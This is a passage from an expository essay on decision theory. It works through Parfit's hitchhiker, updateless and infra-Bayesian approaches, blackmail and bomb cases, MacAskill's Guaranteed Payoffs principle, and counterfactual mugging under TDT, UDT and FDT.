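Consider two decision procedures, Always Pay and Never Pay. Always Pay is consistent with the second model, so we know that o₂ is what a hitchhiker in town would see. To predict any procedure d, including one that could never be in town, the driver computes

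d(f(o₂)) = d(2)

Never Pay outputs "don't pay", so the driver leaves it in the desert. The third model is then the true one, and Never Pay loses $1,000,000. Always Pay outputs "pay", so it gets to town and loses $50. Always Pay also has an impossible input, the number 3, because a perfect driver never leaves it behind.

A commitment about an impossible situation now has a definite meaning, since it is what the procedure returns for a certain input. The procedure does not have to malfunction when it gets such an input, because it can conclude that its model of the world is wrong and that the driver makes mistakes after all.

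The definition can be ambiguous when several sequences of observations lead to the same model. For example, if a hitchhiker would pay on arriving by day but not by night, the question "Would they pay in town?" has no single answer. Leong's remedy is to include such details in the model, even if they seem irrelevant to the decision. The driver must then specify which arrival she means, just as the predictor must specify whether she is predicting the response to a full box or an empty one.

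### Objections to impossible inputs

One commenter on Leong's post objected to his claim that if you are in a situation, it must be possible. We can reason about what happens in an impossible situation, and the people we imagine in it may not be able to tell that it is impossible. If they always assume their situation is possible, they will sometimes be wrong. Such mistakes can harm you, because a driver in the real world may base her decision on what you would do in a situation that never arises.

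The commenter also thought Leong was wrong to call questions about impossible situations meaningless, because we can reason about such a situation if we can find out what a chooser does with an input that represents it. This disagreement is mainly about words, since Leong said he had meant only that impossible situations are all logically equivalent, whereas the inputs describing them are different.

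They disagree more substantially about where the contradiction arises. The commenter would first remove the chooser from the description of the world, leaving a hole wherever the chooser's decision has an effect. One hole is in town and another is in the driver's prediction. We then put "don't pay" into both holes, so the driver predicts no payment and drives away. Nothing contradicts this, because the description no longer includes a chooser whose decision procedure produces a different choice. A perfect predictor causes no special trouble on this approach, since her prediction is another place where the decision appears.

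The commenter admitted that finding the right holes is difficult. If Carl answers "no", his decision is, in a purely logical sense, equal to every "no" that anyone has ever said or written. Supposing that he answers "yes" could then mean changing all of them.

Leong accepted that filling in the holes gives the correct answer, but he wanted to know which fact about an actual hitchhiker the filled-in "don't pay" describes. It can't describe something Carl does, because he never reaches town. It might describe what he would do if he could reason about contradictory situations without concluding that everything is true, but many choosers can't reason that way. Every real chooser does something when given an input, even if it only crashes, so Leong thought facts about responses to inputs were a firmer basis.

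In a later exchange, the commenter partly conceded the point, agreeing that UDT can't handle the problem either if we don't allow impossible scenes. People usually treat the desert and the town as separate scenes, so we can place in town a hitchhiker who remembers that the driver expected no payment and drove away. This scene is impossible, but the hitchhiker in it can still decide whether to pay. Leong replied that UDT already handles the problem, but without an explanation or justification for what it does.

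### Updateless decision theory

Dai's original version of UDT, now known as UDT 1.0, treats the chooser as a program S that takes an input X, containing everything the chooser has seen, and returns an output Y. S also has a description of the world as one or more programs, in which S itself may appear in several places. In the hitchhiker's world, S appears in the driver's forecast and, if she stops, in the hitchhiker standing in town.

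S considers each possible output and asks how the world would run if S returned that output for X. Dai calls the part of the program that answers this its mathematical intuition. It assigns probabilities to complete histories E of the world, and S chooses the Y that maximises

Σ P_Y(E) · U(E)

where P_Y(E) is the probability of history E on the supposition that S(X) = Y, and U(E) is how much S values that history.

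Like Fiona, S uses its observation only to identify which output it is choosing, so the sum still includes histories in which nobody sees X. Suppose X is "you are in town" and the driver predicts perfectly. If S returns "pay", the driver picks the hitchhiker up, and the history is worth $999,000. If S returns "don't pay", the driver leaves, and the history is worth nothing. So S pays, even though in the second history the hitchhiker never reaches town and S could not have received X.

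UDT 1.0 chooses its response to each input separately, and Dai found a fault in this. In an example from 2010, someone copies you and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each must choose A or B without talking to the other, and each gets $10 if they choose differently. The best output for each input depends on the output for the other. Since both copies reason the same way, they may well both choose A.

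In UDT 1.1, S first chooses a complete map from inputs to outputs, then looks up the output for the input it received. The map "1 gives A, 2 gives B" earns $10 for each copy. The reverse map does equally well, so the program also needs a fixed tie-breaking rule, which both copies will share.

The same fault can cost nearly a million dollars in the version of the open-box problem where a perfect predictor fills the box only if you would one-box whether you saw it full or empty. If S expects to two-box at a full box, its best output for "empty" is to two-box, which earns $1,000 instead of nothing. If it expects to two-box at an empty box, its output for "full" makes no difference, so it may two-box there too. UDT 1.0 can therefore settle on two-boxing everywhere and earn $1,000. UDT 1.1 compares all four maps and chooses to one-box everywhere, earning $1,000,000.

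The map needs entries even for observations that never occur, because the choice of map determines which observations can occur. With a perfect driver, being in town is impossible if the map assigns "don't pay" to that observation and certain if it assigns "pay". We can't delete the entry before choosing the map, because we would already have to know that it is "don't pay". The driver also uses this entry to decide whether to give the ride, so it matters even if nobody ever acts on it.

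When Leong reread the description of UDT, he realised that it already used a method very similar to his own. He sees two advantages in his version. It makes explicit that the maps cover observations a chooser couldn't make without contradiction. It also makes clear that a predictor forecasts responses to inputs, which matters when no consistent situation corresponds to the input.

Meacham reached a similar theory in academic philosophy. *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) asks whether it counts against a decision theory that its followers do badly only when they can't bind themselves in advance. It describes a theory on which you follow the comprehensive strategy that had the highest expected utility by your initial credences, your degrees of belief before any evidence. A follower with a high enough initial credence in meeting such drivers pays in town without having made any promise. So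 far, this agrees with UDT 1.1.

Meacham's theory treats the chooser as a person picking a strategy for their own life, while Dai's treats the chooser as a program that may also be running elsewhere and that counts the effects of its output wherever it runs. This makes little difference for a single hitchhiker, but it matters for the two copies, who are separate people running the same program.

### Making wrong predictions too good to worry about

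UDT leaves it to the program's mathematical intuition to evaluate counterpossibles. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel set out in 2020, can reach many of the same choices without using counterpossibles. They designed it for agents that learn about a world too complicated for them to describe completely. Such an agent can leave part of the world uncertain without assigning probabilities to it. It evaluates each policy by the worst result this part could produce, and picks the policy whose worst result is best.

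We model a perfect predictor with one possible world for each prediction she might make, without assuming which world is real. Each world fixes its prediction in advance and gives the highest possible reward if the chooser does something else. A chooser who judges each policy by its worst case can therefore ignore the worlds where that policy would make the prediction wrong, so the policy's value depends only on the remaining worlds.

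In the closed-box problem there are two such worlds:

- In one, she predicted one-boxing and the box is full. One-boxing pays $1,000,000, and two-boxing contradicts the prediction, so it gets the highest reward.
- In the other, she predicted two-boxing and the box is empty. Two-boxing pays $1,000, and one-boxing gets the highest reward.

The worst result is $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, so the chooser one-boxes.

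A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, an introduction to the theory, objected that this looks like evidential decision theory (EDT) with zero probability assigned to wrong predictions. The two theories do give the same answer when the box is closed. They differ when the chooser observes something first, because Eve, who follows EDT, compares acts after updating on the observation, while the infra-Bayesian chooser compares policies.

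Another complaint is that the huge reward is an artificial way of excluding cases a theorist wants to ignore. Brittany Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* uses a later formulation without the reward. When an act contradicts the prediction, that history stops and its probability is removed from the total. Gelb measures policies by expected loss, so the missing probability adds no loss and has the same effect as the best possible result. The mathematics is tidier, but someone still has to specify which histories stop.

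Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working agent of this kind and had it play a closed-box game with prizes of $10 and $1. It one-boxed when the predictor's accuracy was above 55% and two-boxed when it was below, which is the best policy for those prizes. The agent knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. The program calculated the prediction directly from the agent's policy, so it didn't need to reward mismatches. The experiment therefore didn't test how the device performs when the chooser can see into the box.

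### Where the device fails

With a perfect driver, the device gives no reason to pay. Again there are two worlds, one for each prediction:

| | You would pay in town | You would keep the money |
|---|---|---|
| She predicted payment, so you are in town | $999,000 | Contradiction, highest reward |
| She predicted no payment, so you are in the desert | $0 | $0 |
| Worst result | $0 | $0 |

The failure comes from the second row. If the driver wrongly predicts that the hitchhiker won't pay, she drives away, and the hitchhiker never gets a chance to prove her wrong. A hitchhiker who would pay ought to be able to ignore this case, but it contains no contradiction, so the worst-case chooser has to consider it. As a result, paying and not paying come out equal.

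Gelb finds the same tie in the open-box problem under the usual filling rule. The worst case is an empty box and $1,000, whether or not the chooser would leave the $1,000 on seeing the million. A learning agent of this kind may take or leave the $1,000 when the box is full, and either way it learns to expect an empty box.

The device works if the predictor instead decides by how she expects you to respond to an empty box. If she expects you to take both boxes when you see an empty one, she leaves it empty, so you face the situation her prediction was about. You can contradict her by taking only the empty box, and the worst-case chooser can therefore ignore her. Gelb's calculation then recommends the contrary policy, which earns $1,001,000 under this rule.

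Gelb calls the condition that separates these cases *pseudocausality*. Roughly, every policy that does worse than the best one must have some chance of visibly acting differently from it. Parfit's hitchhiker fails this condition. Never Pay does much worse than Always Pay, but an agent following it stays in the desert and does nothing there that an agent following Always Pay wouldn't also do. When the condition holds, a worst-case chooser who faces the problem repeatedly can do as well in the long run as the best policy.

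### Why a little noise helps

Suppose the predictor bases its prediction on how the agent would respond to a full box. It never misjudges one-boxers, but it mistakenly fills the box for two-boxers 1% of the time. Two-boxers then sometimes see a full box and take both boxes, so their behavior observably differs from that of one-boxers, and the condition holds.

This doesn't help in a single game. A one-boxer's worst case is the world in which the predictor predicted two-boxing. There is now a 1% chance that the box is full by mistake. One-boxing would then contradict the prediction, so that case counts as the best result, $1,001,000. The other 99% pays $1,000, for an average of $11,000. A two-boxer in the same world actually collects $1,001,000 in 1% of cases, so the two policies still tie.

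In repeated games, one contradiction is enough to remove the whole history from the worst case. If she expected two-boxing every time, a one-boxer would have only a 0.99ⁿ chance of getting through n games without contradicting her. For 100 games that is about 37%. Following Gelb's method, and letting the predictions differ from game to game in whatever way is worst for the chooser, gives these worst-case scores per game:

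| Number of games | One-box if full, two-box if empty | Always two-box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| 2 | $20,900 | $11,000 |
| 100 | about $635,000 | $11,000 |
| 1,000 | about $964,000 | $11,000 |

These scores differ from actual winnings because they count contradictions as if they paid the top prize. The one-boxer collects $1,000,000 in every game. But the worst-case chooser decides by these scores, and one-boxing scores higher from the second game onward. Its score approaches $1,000,000 as the number of games grows.

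An infinite reward for contradictions would make repetition unnecessary. Any chance of an infinite reward, however small, has infinite value, so giving every possible contradiction a vanishingly small probability would be enough. One version of the 2020 theory does this and can represent the perfect driver, but the mathematics is more awkward and the driver in the model is no longer quite perfect.

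Another response is to accept the failure. An agent that learns has to give up a hypothesis when it observes something the hypothesis rules out. If it believes a perfect driver has judged it to be a non-payer, and then finds itself in town, it should conclude that it was wrong about the driver. Asking it to keep following the policy that was best under the discarded hypothesis conflicts with how it learns everything else. On this view, a problem is a fair test of a learner only if the learner has some chance of discovering that a bad policy is bad.

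That is a reasonable limit on what someone can learn from experience, but it doesn't settle what the hitchhiker should do. A hitchhiker who already knows how the driver chooses doesn't need to learn by trial and error, and can work out in the desert that only people who would pay get a ride.

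## Blackmail and a bomb, where the recommended choice conflicts with what is seen

When Fiona sees the million and leaves the thousand dollars behind, she does what the predictor expected and goes home with the million. When she pays the driver in town, she has already had the ride. In both cases, the act FDT recommends is consistent with what she sees, even if the predictor is never wrong.

In some blackmail cases and in a case about a bomb, FDT's recommendation conflicts with what Fiona sees. The predictor puts people in these situations only if she expects them to give in, and FDT recommends refusing. If the predictor is never wrong, Fiona can't be in the situation, just as Carl could never find a full box. If the predictor is occasionally wrong, Fiona sometimes suffers a huge loss that she could have avoided by paying a small sum. These cases are therefore a harder test of FDT than the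 open box, where the person who follows its advice at least gets the million.

### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares take this case from a 2015 paper by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both you and her. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of you, unless you wire her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, even she can't stop it. She wants the money but not the exposure, so she starts the program if and only if she predicts that you would pay. The program then sends you a letter explaining all this. You have just received the letter and must decide whether to pay.

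Carl and Eve both pay, because the program is already running and $1,000 is less than $1,000,000. A blackmailer who knows how they reason can therefore blackmail them safely. Both would have paid beforehand to commit themselves to refusing.

Fiona refuses to pay for the same reason that she one-boxes when she sees a full box. She reasons that if her decision function returned "pay" on the input "letter", the blackmailer would foresee this and take $1,000 from her. If it returned "refuse", the blackmailer would leave her alone, which is a better result.

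Now suppose the blackmailer makes mistakes. She always recognises people who would pay, but with probability e she wrongly expects a refuser to pay. The average losses are:

- paying: $1,000
- refusing: e × $1,000,000

Refusing costs less on average than paying when the error rate e is below 1,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.1%. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, e is 0.09%, so refusers lose $900 on average and Fiona refuses. They say she would pay if e were 0.011%, but refusers would then lose only $110 on average. They evidently meant 0.11%, at which the average loss is $1,100.

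So FDT sometimes recommends giving in to blackmail. If a blackmailer sends letters to everyone without predicting anything, Fiona pays her, because refusing would not make the letters any less likely.

A clever blackmailer could try to exploit the threshold by deliberately sending letters to 0.11% of the people she expects to refuse. Fiona's calculation would then favor paying, and the blackmailer would collect $1,000 from her every time. Fiona could answer that the blackmailer makes these errors only because they lead people like Fiona to pay. In that case the error rate would also depend on Fiona's decision function, and her graph would need another arrow. Yudkowsky and Soares's example avoids this complication by treating the error rate as fixed.

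### Refusing with the letter in hand

If a blackmailer with an error rate of 0.09% targets 10,000 people who would all refuse to pay, nine of them get a letter, refuse, and lose a million dollars each, for a total of $9 million. If all 10,000 would have paid, they would all have received letters and lost $1,000 each, for a total of $10 million. The policy of refusing saves an average of $100 per person, but the whole cost falls on nine people, each of whom could have paid $1,000 instead.

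If only those nine had paid, the group would have lost just $9,000. But the blackmailer predicts what each person would do on getting a letter, and all 10,000 would be in the same position if they got one. If they would all pay once a letter arrived, the blackmailer would write to every one of them.

Fiona refuses because a decision function that returned "pay" here would have attracted letters much more often. She isn't hoping to stop the program or make the letter disappear, and she knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that refusing will ruin her. Yudkowsky and Soares add that she wouldn't want to switch to CDT for the afternoon, because she evaluates that switch the same way and concludes that it would make her an easier target.

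In Schwarz's version, you face ruin unless you pay a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and you are certain that you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't deter anyone. FDT recommends refusing because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz finds this "insane". He replies that "not being blackmailed isn't on the table", since you can choose only between losing a dollar and losing everything.

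One of Schwarz's readers objected that FDT does pay if the demand is small enough compared with the chance of a mistake. The calculation above supports this. If ruin costs $1,000,000, Fiona refuses to pay $1 only if fewer than one refuser in a million gets a letter. Schwarz accepted the point, but his example still works because he can make the blackmailer as reliable as he likes without making her perfect.

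He also concedes that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population. As with the open box, he prefers to compare people who face the same choice. Among those holding a letter, the ones who pay do far better. He admits that he can't prove, from premises Yudkowsky and Soares would accept, that his comparison is the right one or that paying is rational.

Schwarz suggests that you can also resist blackmail by caring about something besides money. If you are so proud that you would rather be ruined along with your blackmailer than pay her, CDT itself recommends refusing, and a blackmailer who knows this leaves you alone. People could have evolved this protection without evolving a new decision theory. In mechanical blackmail, your pride would have to be worth more than $999,000 to you.

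The reader who had raised the point about small demands answered that this confuses what people want with how they try to get it. Once the letter has arrived, a proud person who refuses gets what they want most. Refusing doesn't do this for Fiona, who cares only about the money, and pride gives people a reason to refuse only when there is someone to defy.

### A letter about termites

Soares and Fallenstein's other case, XOR blackmail, shows that resisting a blackmail letter doesn't always require FDT. XOR means "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

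You have heard a rumor that termites have infested your house, which would cost you $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and predicts what you would do on receiving a certain letter. She sends it if and only if exactly one of these statements is true:

- you have no termites, and you will pay her $1,000 on receiving the letter;
- you have termites, and you will not pay on receiving the letter.

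The letter explains this rule. Yudkowsky and Soares assume for simplicity that she is never wrong, which gives these results:

| | No termites | Termites |
|---|---|---|
| You would pay | Letter, and you lose $1,000 | No letter, and you lose $1,000,000 |
| You would refuse | No letter, and you lose nothing | Letter, and you lose $1,000,000 |

Eve has received the letter, so she considers only the two cells with a letter. If she pays, she has no termites and loses $1,000. If she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000. Paying would be much better news, so she pays.

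But paying doesn't get rid of termites. If p is the probability of termites before any letter arrives, payers lose (1 − p) × $1,000 more than refusers on average. With an even chance of termites, the average loss is $500,500 for payers and $500,000 for refusers. If Eve is a payer, the letter tells her that she has no termites, and the predictor profits by charging her $1,000 for the news.

The usual defenses of EDT don't help Eve. One is the "tickle defense", according to which people who already know their own inclinations learn nothing more from their acts. Another is that people should choose an act that still looks best once they assume they have decided on it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Eve pays even if she knows herself perfectly and knows that she will pay. She would do better if she chose a policy before any letter came. At that stage, being willing to pay is no evidence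 about termites, so she could compare whole rows of the table and see that refusing is cheaper.

Carl refuses because his house either had termites before he opened the letter or it didn't. The probability he now gives to termites is the same whether or not he pays, and paying costs $1,000.

Fiona refuses to pay because her decision function's output for "letter" affects whether she gets the letter but not whether she has termites. She compares the two rows and picks the option that costs less.

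Suppose Carl and Fiona each have a letter and a house full of termites. They disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Carl says he would still have had the letter and the termites, and would also have lost $1,000. That would mean an infallible predictor had made a mistake. Fiona says she would have had the termites but no letter, because the predictor would have foreseen that she would pay.

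Refusing is consistent with what Fiona sees in this case. Refusers who have termites always get the letter, so she can receive it and refuse without anyone having made a mistake. In mechanical blackmail, a refuser gets a letter only if someone has made a mistake.

### The bomb

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) gives a case with no blackmailer and higher stakes. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and taking it means you will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated you to predict your choice. If she predicted Right, she put a bomb in Left, and if she predicted Left, she left it empty. Only one in a trillion trillion of her predictions was wrong. She left a note explaining that she put the bomb in Left because she predicted you would take Right. You are the last person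 in the universe, you have a happy life, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

The story doesn't specify what the simulated person saw. One of MacAskill's commenters points out that if the simulated person saw an empty Left box, they would have taken it. The predictor would then have left the real Left box empty, so if you see a bomb there, she has made a mistake. Taking Right wouldn't have changed her prediction, because she predicted what you would do if you saw an empty Left box, so UDT also recommends taking Right.

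The note causes a similar problem. If your choice could depend on what the note says, the predictor has to decide what to write before she can predict your response to it. We can solve both problems as we did for the open box, by having her predict your response to one fixed observation. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) does this by specifying that she predicted what you would do if you saw a bomb in Left.

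On this reading, the bomb has the same structure as mechanical blackmail, with $100 as the price of giving in. Let L be the value you put on your life in dollars. The average losses are:

- taking Left on seeing the bomb: L / 10²⁴
- taking Right on seeing the bomb: almost exactly $100

FDT therefore recommends Left unless L is more than about 10²⁶ dollars, far more than all the money in the world. If you value your life at $10 million, Fiona's calculation favors Left whenever the predictor errs less than once in 100,000 cases. MacAskill's predictor errs ten million trillion times less often than that.

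CDT and EDT both take Right, since the bomb is visible and $100 is a small price for a life.

If this happened to you, you would probably doubt what you had heard about the predictor. Perhaps she put bombs in everybody's Left box. If you value your life at $10 million and, before seeing the boxes, thought the chance of this was more than 1 in 100,000, FDT would also recommend Right. So in any realistic version, Fiona would probably pay the $100. But MacAskill stipulates the error rate, and FDT has to give an answer for the case as he describes it.

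### Guaranteed payoffs

MacAskill uses the bomb to support a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which taking Left violates. Under this principle, if you are certain about the state of the world and the payoff of each act, you should choose the act with the highest payoff. He thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy it, because nobody needs a theory of probability to choose between two known results.

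You might object that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of anything about the world. MacAskill answers that you are certain of whatever you count as your evidence, and that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well.

Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of the essay, replies that complete certainty would include certainty about what you are going to do. He adds that the story needs uncertainty, because it has to include the predictor's error rate. If MacAskill had described only a box with a bomb and a box that costs $100, with no predictor, FDT would recommend Right, as every other theory does.

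Several other commenters reject the principle because, in other cases, it tells you not to pay the driver once you are in town and to take both boxes when you see the million. One of them adds the example of nuclear deterrence. A country that is sure to retaliate is unlikely to be attacked, but retaliating does it no good once the missiles are on their way, so a country known to follow the principle couldn't deter anyone.

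The hitchhiker is a stronger counterexample than deterrence. Most people who discuss the hitchhiker think you should pay, but many people think it would be monstrous to launch the missiles once deterrence has failed, however useful it was to seem willing. Paying the driver leaves you alive and $1,000 poorer, whereas a country that retaliates gains nothing, and neither does someone who takes the bomb.

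This suggests a compromise in which you stick to a policy only while it has left you better off than you would have been without it. You would then pay the driver and leave the thousand dollars beside the million, but you would also pay the blackmailer and take Right. The compromise agrees with many people's intuitions, but a predictor would foresee that you would give in, so you would always get the blackmail letter and always find the bomb. Fiona would say that you are paying $100 to insure against something that would happen to her once in a trillion trillion times.

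MacAskill prefers to judge acts and dispositions separately. On his view, which he calls global causal decision theory, the right act is the one with the best effects, and the same goes for dispositions. It can therefore be right to be the sort of person who refuses blackmail but wrong to refuse it. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are really asking which decision procedure it is best to have, while CDT and EDT are about which acts are right, so he finds it odd to treat their theory as a rival to the other two.

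In the bomb case, this view implies that before the prediction you should become someone who would take Left on seeing the bomb, but that once you see it you should take Right. Nobody can do both, because anyone who would take Right on seeing the bomb hasn't become someone who would take Left. MacAskill doesn't consider this a contradiction, since a good disposition can lead to a bad act. Demski thinks something has gone wrong, because he expects the best procedures to follow the best policies, and the best policies to prescribe the best acts.

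### Judging the choice before the bomb is visible

Demski judges acts by UDT's standard, which ranks whole policies before anyone has observed anything. By that standard, Left is clearly the best response to the bomb. He compares someone who sees the bomb and regrets being the kind of person who takes Left to a gambler who loses at odds of a trillion trillion to one and then calls the bet irrational. In game theory, too, a player's best overall strategy can include a move that would be bad if the player ever had to make it. MacAskill's principle instead requires every move to be best from the point where it is made.

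MacAskill objects that judging acts by earlier beliefs would make us ignore what we learn. Suppose you thought you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then you tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. He says you should still choose avocado if you judge by your earlier beliefs. Demski replies that a policy can respond to information. "Choose whichever you find you like" was a better policy than "always choose avocado", even by your earlier beliefs, so UDT picks hummus. Learning which sandwich you like doesn't affect what anyone predicted about you, so you can update on it. But with the bomb, your response to what you see also affects what you are likely to see.

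Vaniver works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their paper, and compares MacAskill's argument to calling people fools for boarding a plane that later crashed. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) quotes the comparison with approval. The passengers made a reasonable choice given what they knew, and we should judge them by that.

Both comparisons are good defenses of having been someone who would take Left, but they are less helpful when you are standing in front of the bomb. The gambler can't take back the bet, and the passengers didn't know their plane would crash, whereas you can see the bomb and still take Right. You are more like a passenger who notices during boarding that an engine is on fire and can get off for $100.

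Defenders can improve the comparison by supposing that a saboteur sets fire to the engines of people he expects to get off if they see a fire, and almost never touches anyone else's. Passengers willing to get off regularly find their engine on fire, while those who would stay almost never do. You can't plan to stay but make an exception for a real fire, because the saboteur predicted what you would do about a real fire. This is the best form of the defenders' reply, and it answers anyone who thinks they could have the benefits of taking Left and still take Right when it matters.

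But the passenger looking at the fire still gains nothing by staying. They lose $100 if they get off and die if they stay. The saboteur expected them to get off, and he almost never targets people who would stay. Fiona thinks people who would get off are worse off, and on average she is right. Schwarz and MacAskill think this doesn't matter now, because the passenger can no longer be one of the people whose engine is fine.

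### A situation that almost never arises

*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* also stresses that people who would take Left almost never see the bomb. If eight billion such people each faced the boxes once a day, one of them would find a bomb about every 340 billion years. Eight billion people who would take Right would find bombs every day and together pay $800 billion a day to avoid them.

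This is a strong reason to want to be someone who would take Left, and to design other agents to do the same. It also weakens an argument against FDT from its consequences, since a population of FDT followers would almost never lose anyone. But it doesn't give the one unlucky person a reason to take Left, because an event's rarity is a reason not to prepare for it, and this person is already facing the bomb.

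The bomb's rarity does give you evidence about what you will do. Suppose that before you looked, you thought you were a million times more likely to take Left than Right on seeing a bomb. Bombs appear almost every time for people who would take Right and once in 10²⁴ times for people who would take Left. So when you see one, you should think you are 10¹⁸ times more likely to take Right than Left. Almost everyone who sees a bomb and wonders whether to take Left has misjudged what they will do.

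Some defenders go further and say that if you would take Left, you are almost certainly the predictor's simulation. As with the open box, this gives people who care only about themselves no reason to take Left, since only the real person can burn. One of MacAskill's commenters notes that UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns value to whole histories of the world and can't mark one person in a history as "me".

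Another commenter replied that even a selfish person would want to bind themselves to Left before opening their eyes. The first commenter agreed, but said that someone who hadn't made that commitment could still reasonably take Right, unless somebody can show that such selfishness is a mistake.

### Changing the stakes

The bomb may seem like a strong counterexample partly because people are bad at thinking about tiny chances of terrible events. One commenter imagines a button that pays $100 but has one chance in a trillion trillion of burning you to death. The commenter expects most people to refuse to press it, even though the risk is negligible and far smaller than the one people accept when they drive across town to save $100. The commenter therefore suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine.

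With a fine instead of a bomb, FDT recommends Left if the predictor errs less than about one time in eleven. Suppose she errs with probability e in both directions. A policy of taking Left when you see the threatened fine costs e × $1,000 on average. A policy of taking Right costs (1 − e) × $100, because when she wrongly predicts Left you find no fine and can take Left for nothing. The two costs are equal when e is 1/11. Taking Left seems less absurd here, and someone who did it might even be proud of sticking to a policy that usually saves them money.

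The change shows that horror at burning to death accounts for some of our reaction. It doesn't affect MacAskill's principle, because taking Left in front of a visible fine still costs you $900 more than taking Right. Pressing the button carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of death, but taking a box with a bomb in it means certain death. In the bomb case, the tiny probability describes only how unlikely you were to end up in that situation.

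Schwarz's $1 blackmail and Yudkowsky and Soares's $1,000 blackmail are the same kind of test, but nobody burns to death. People who think Fiona should refuse in those cases but take Right here may have stronger feelings about death than about money. They may also think that refusing a blackmailer does some good even when it leaves Fiona worse off, because it punishes the blackmailer or discourages others. Those reasons don't apply in the bomb story, where the predictor is dead and nobody else is left.

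### If the predictor is never wrong

If the predictor is perfect, Fiona, who follows FDT, never sees the bomb or gets the blackmail letter, because she would take Left and would refuse to pay. She also keeps her $100. FDT still recommends an act that violates Guaranteed Payoffs, but its followers are never in a position to perform it.

A reader of Schwarz's post used this to argue that nearly all the cases where FDT does worse than CDT are impossible. Schwarz answered that he had meant the predictors to be fallible. MacAskill's tiny error rate serves the same purpose, because it makes it possible for someone who follows FDT to encounter the bomb.

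Leong and his commenter disagreed about whether the hitchhiker could be in an impossible situation, and the commenters on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* disagree about the same question for the person in this story. One of them insists that whatever is happening to you is real and therefore possible.

Schwarz thinks much the same. He is sure that he is the real version of himself, and he sees nothing he could do to make himself merely hypothetical. That is a fair answer to the claim that refusing to pay would make him vanish, but it doesn't answer the weaker claim that a predictor may need to know how he would respond to a letter she never sends.

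Demski says that a decision theory can do well by making some situations impossible. For example, a blackmailer who predicts perfectly never sends the letter to an agent who would refuse, so the agent never has to refuse.

If you believed the blackmailer was perfect and a letter came anyway, you could still refuse. Refusing would prove she was not perfect, and it would cost you a million dollars.

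## Counterfactual mugging, where the reward lies in a situation that did not occur

In counterfactual mugging, a good policy can cost you money even though the predictor has made no mistake, whereas people who refuse the blackmailer or take the bomb suffer only when the predictor has misjudged them. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a predictor who tells you that she tossed a fair coin and it landed tails. She asks you for $100. She says that if the coin had landed heads, she would have given you $10,000, but only if she had predicted that you would hand over the $100 after tails. She is always honest and never wrong.

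Paying gets you nothing, because the coin has already landed and you will never meet her again. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality, so another version of you could be collecting the $10,000. Nesov rules this out by stipulating that the coin lands tails in virtually every branch.

The reason to pay appears only when you compare policies before the toss:

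| What you would do after tails | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If you had known about the game in advance, you could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if you refused. But you first hear about it after the coin has landed.

Both choices are consistent with what you see. Payers and refusers each see tails half the time, and the predictor is right about all of them. But once you know that the coin landed tails, you can't receive the reward.

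### A node for your own computation

Timeless decision theory (TDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) recommend different actions in counterfactual mugging, although both recommend one-boxing when you see a full box.

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, starts from Pearl's causal diagrams, in which two variables that don't influence each other should be independent once you know all their causes. The matching calculators seem to break this rule. Even if you know how each calculator works and which keys somebody pressed, their displays remain correlated for you until you do the sum yourself. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the result of the computation, with an arrow to every physical process that runs it.

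A chooser also runs a computation, so the diagram has a node for the computation's output, with arrows to the chooser's act and to any accurate prediction of that act. Like Fiona, a follower of TDT considers each possible output and picks the one with the best result.

The arrows missing from the causal diagram matter just as much as those in it. Yudkowsky imagines a gene that makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and to chewing gum, though the gum gives some protection against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die of abscesses, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among people without the gene, the figures are 8% and 11%. As with the smoking lesion, no arrow runs from your output to the hidden cause, so a follower of TDT chews gum.

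In basic TDT, unlike in FDT, you first use your observations to revise your beliefs about whatever your output doesn't influence. Then you set the output and recalculate whatever it does influence, even if the result contradicts what you saw.

Suppose you see a full box and the predictor is perfect. Her prediction and the contents of the box both depend on your output, so you get the same values as Fiona and one-box. According to Arbital, this updating form of TDT gets the best result here, but not in every problem of this kind.

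Even here, the calculation may not always favor one-boxing if the predictor is fallible. If you were sure you would two-box, you will take a full box as proof that the predictor has made an error, and you will hold that error fixed while comparing outputs. With a predictor who is right 99 times in 100, the calculation favors one-boxing only if you gave yourself more than about a 1% chance of one-boxing beforehand.

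In counterfactual mugging, your output still influences the prediction but not the coin. Once you update on the coin having landed tails, it stays tails whichever output you consider. If you set your output to "pay", the predictor expects you to pay, but after tails she gives you nothing for that. Paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so a follower of TDT refuses.

A follower of UDT pays, because they follow the policy that was best before the toss. Fiona, who follows FDT, also pays if she still starts from equal probabilities for heads and tails. Carl and Eve refuse.

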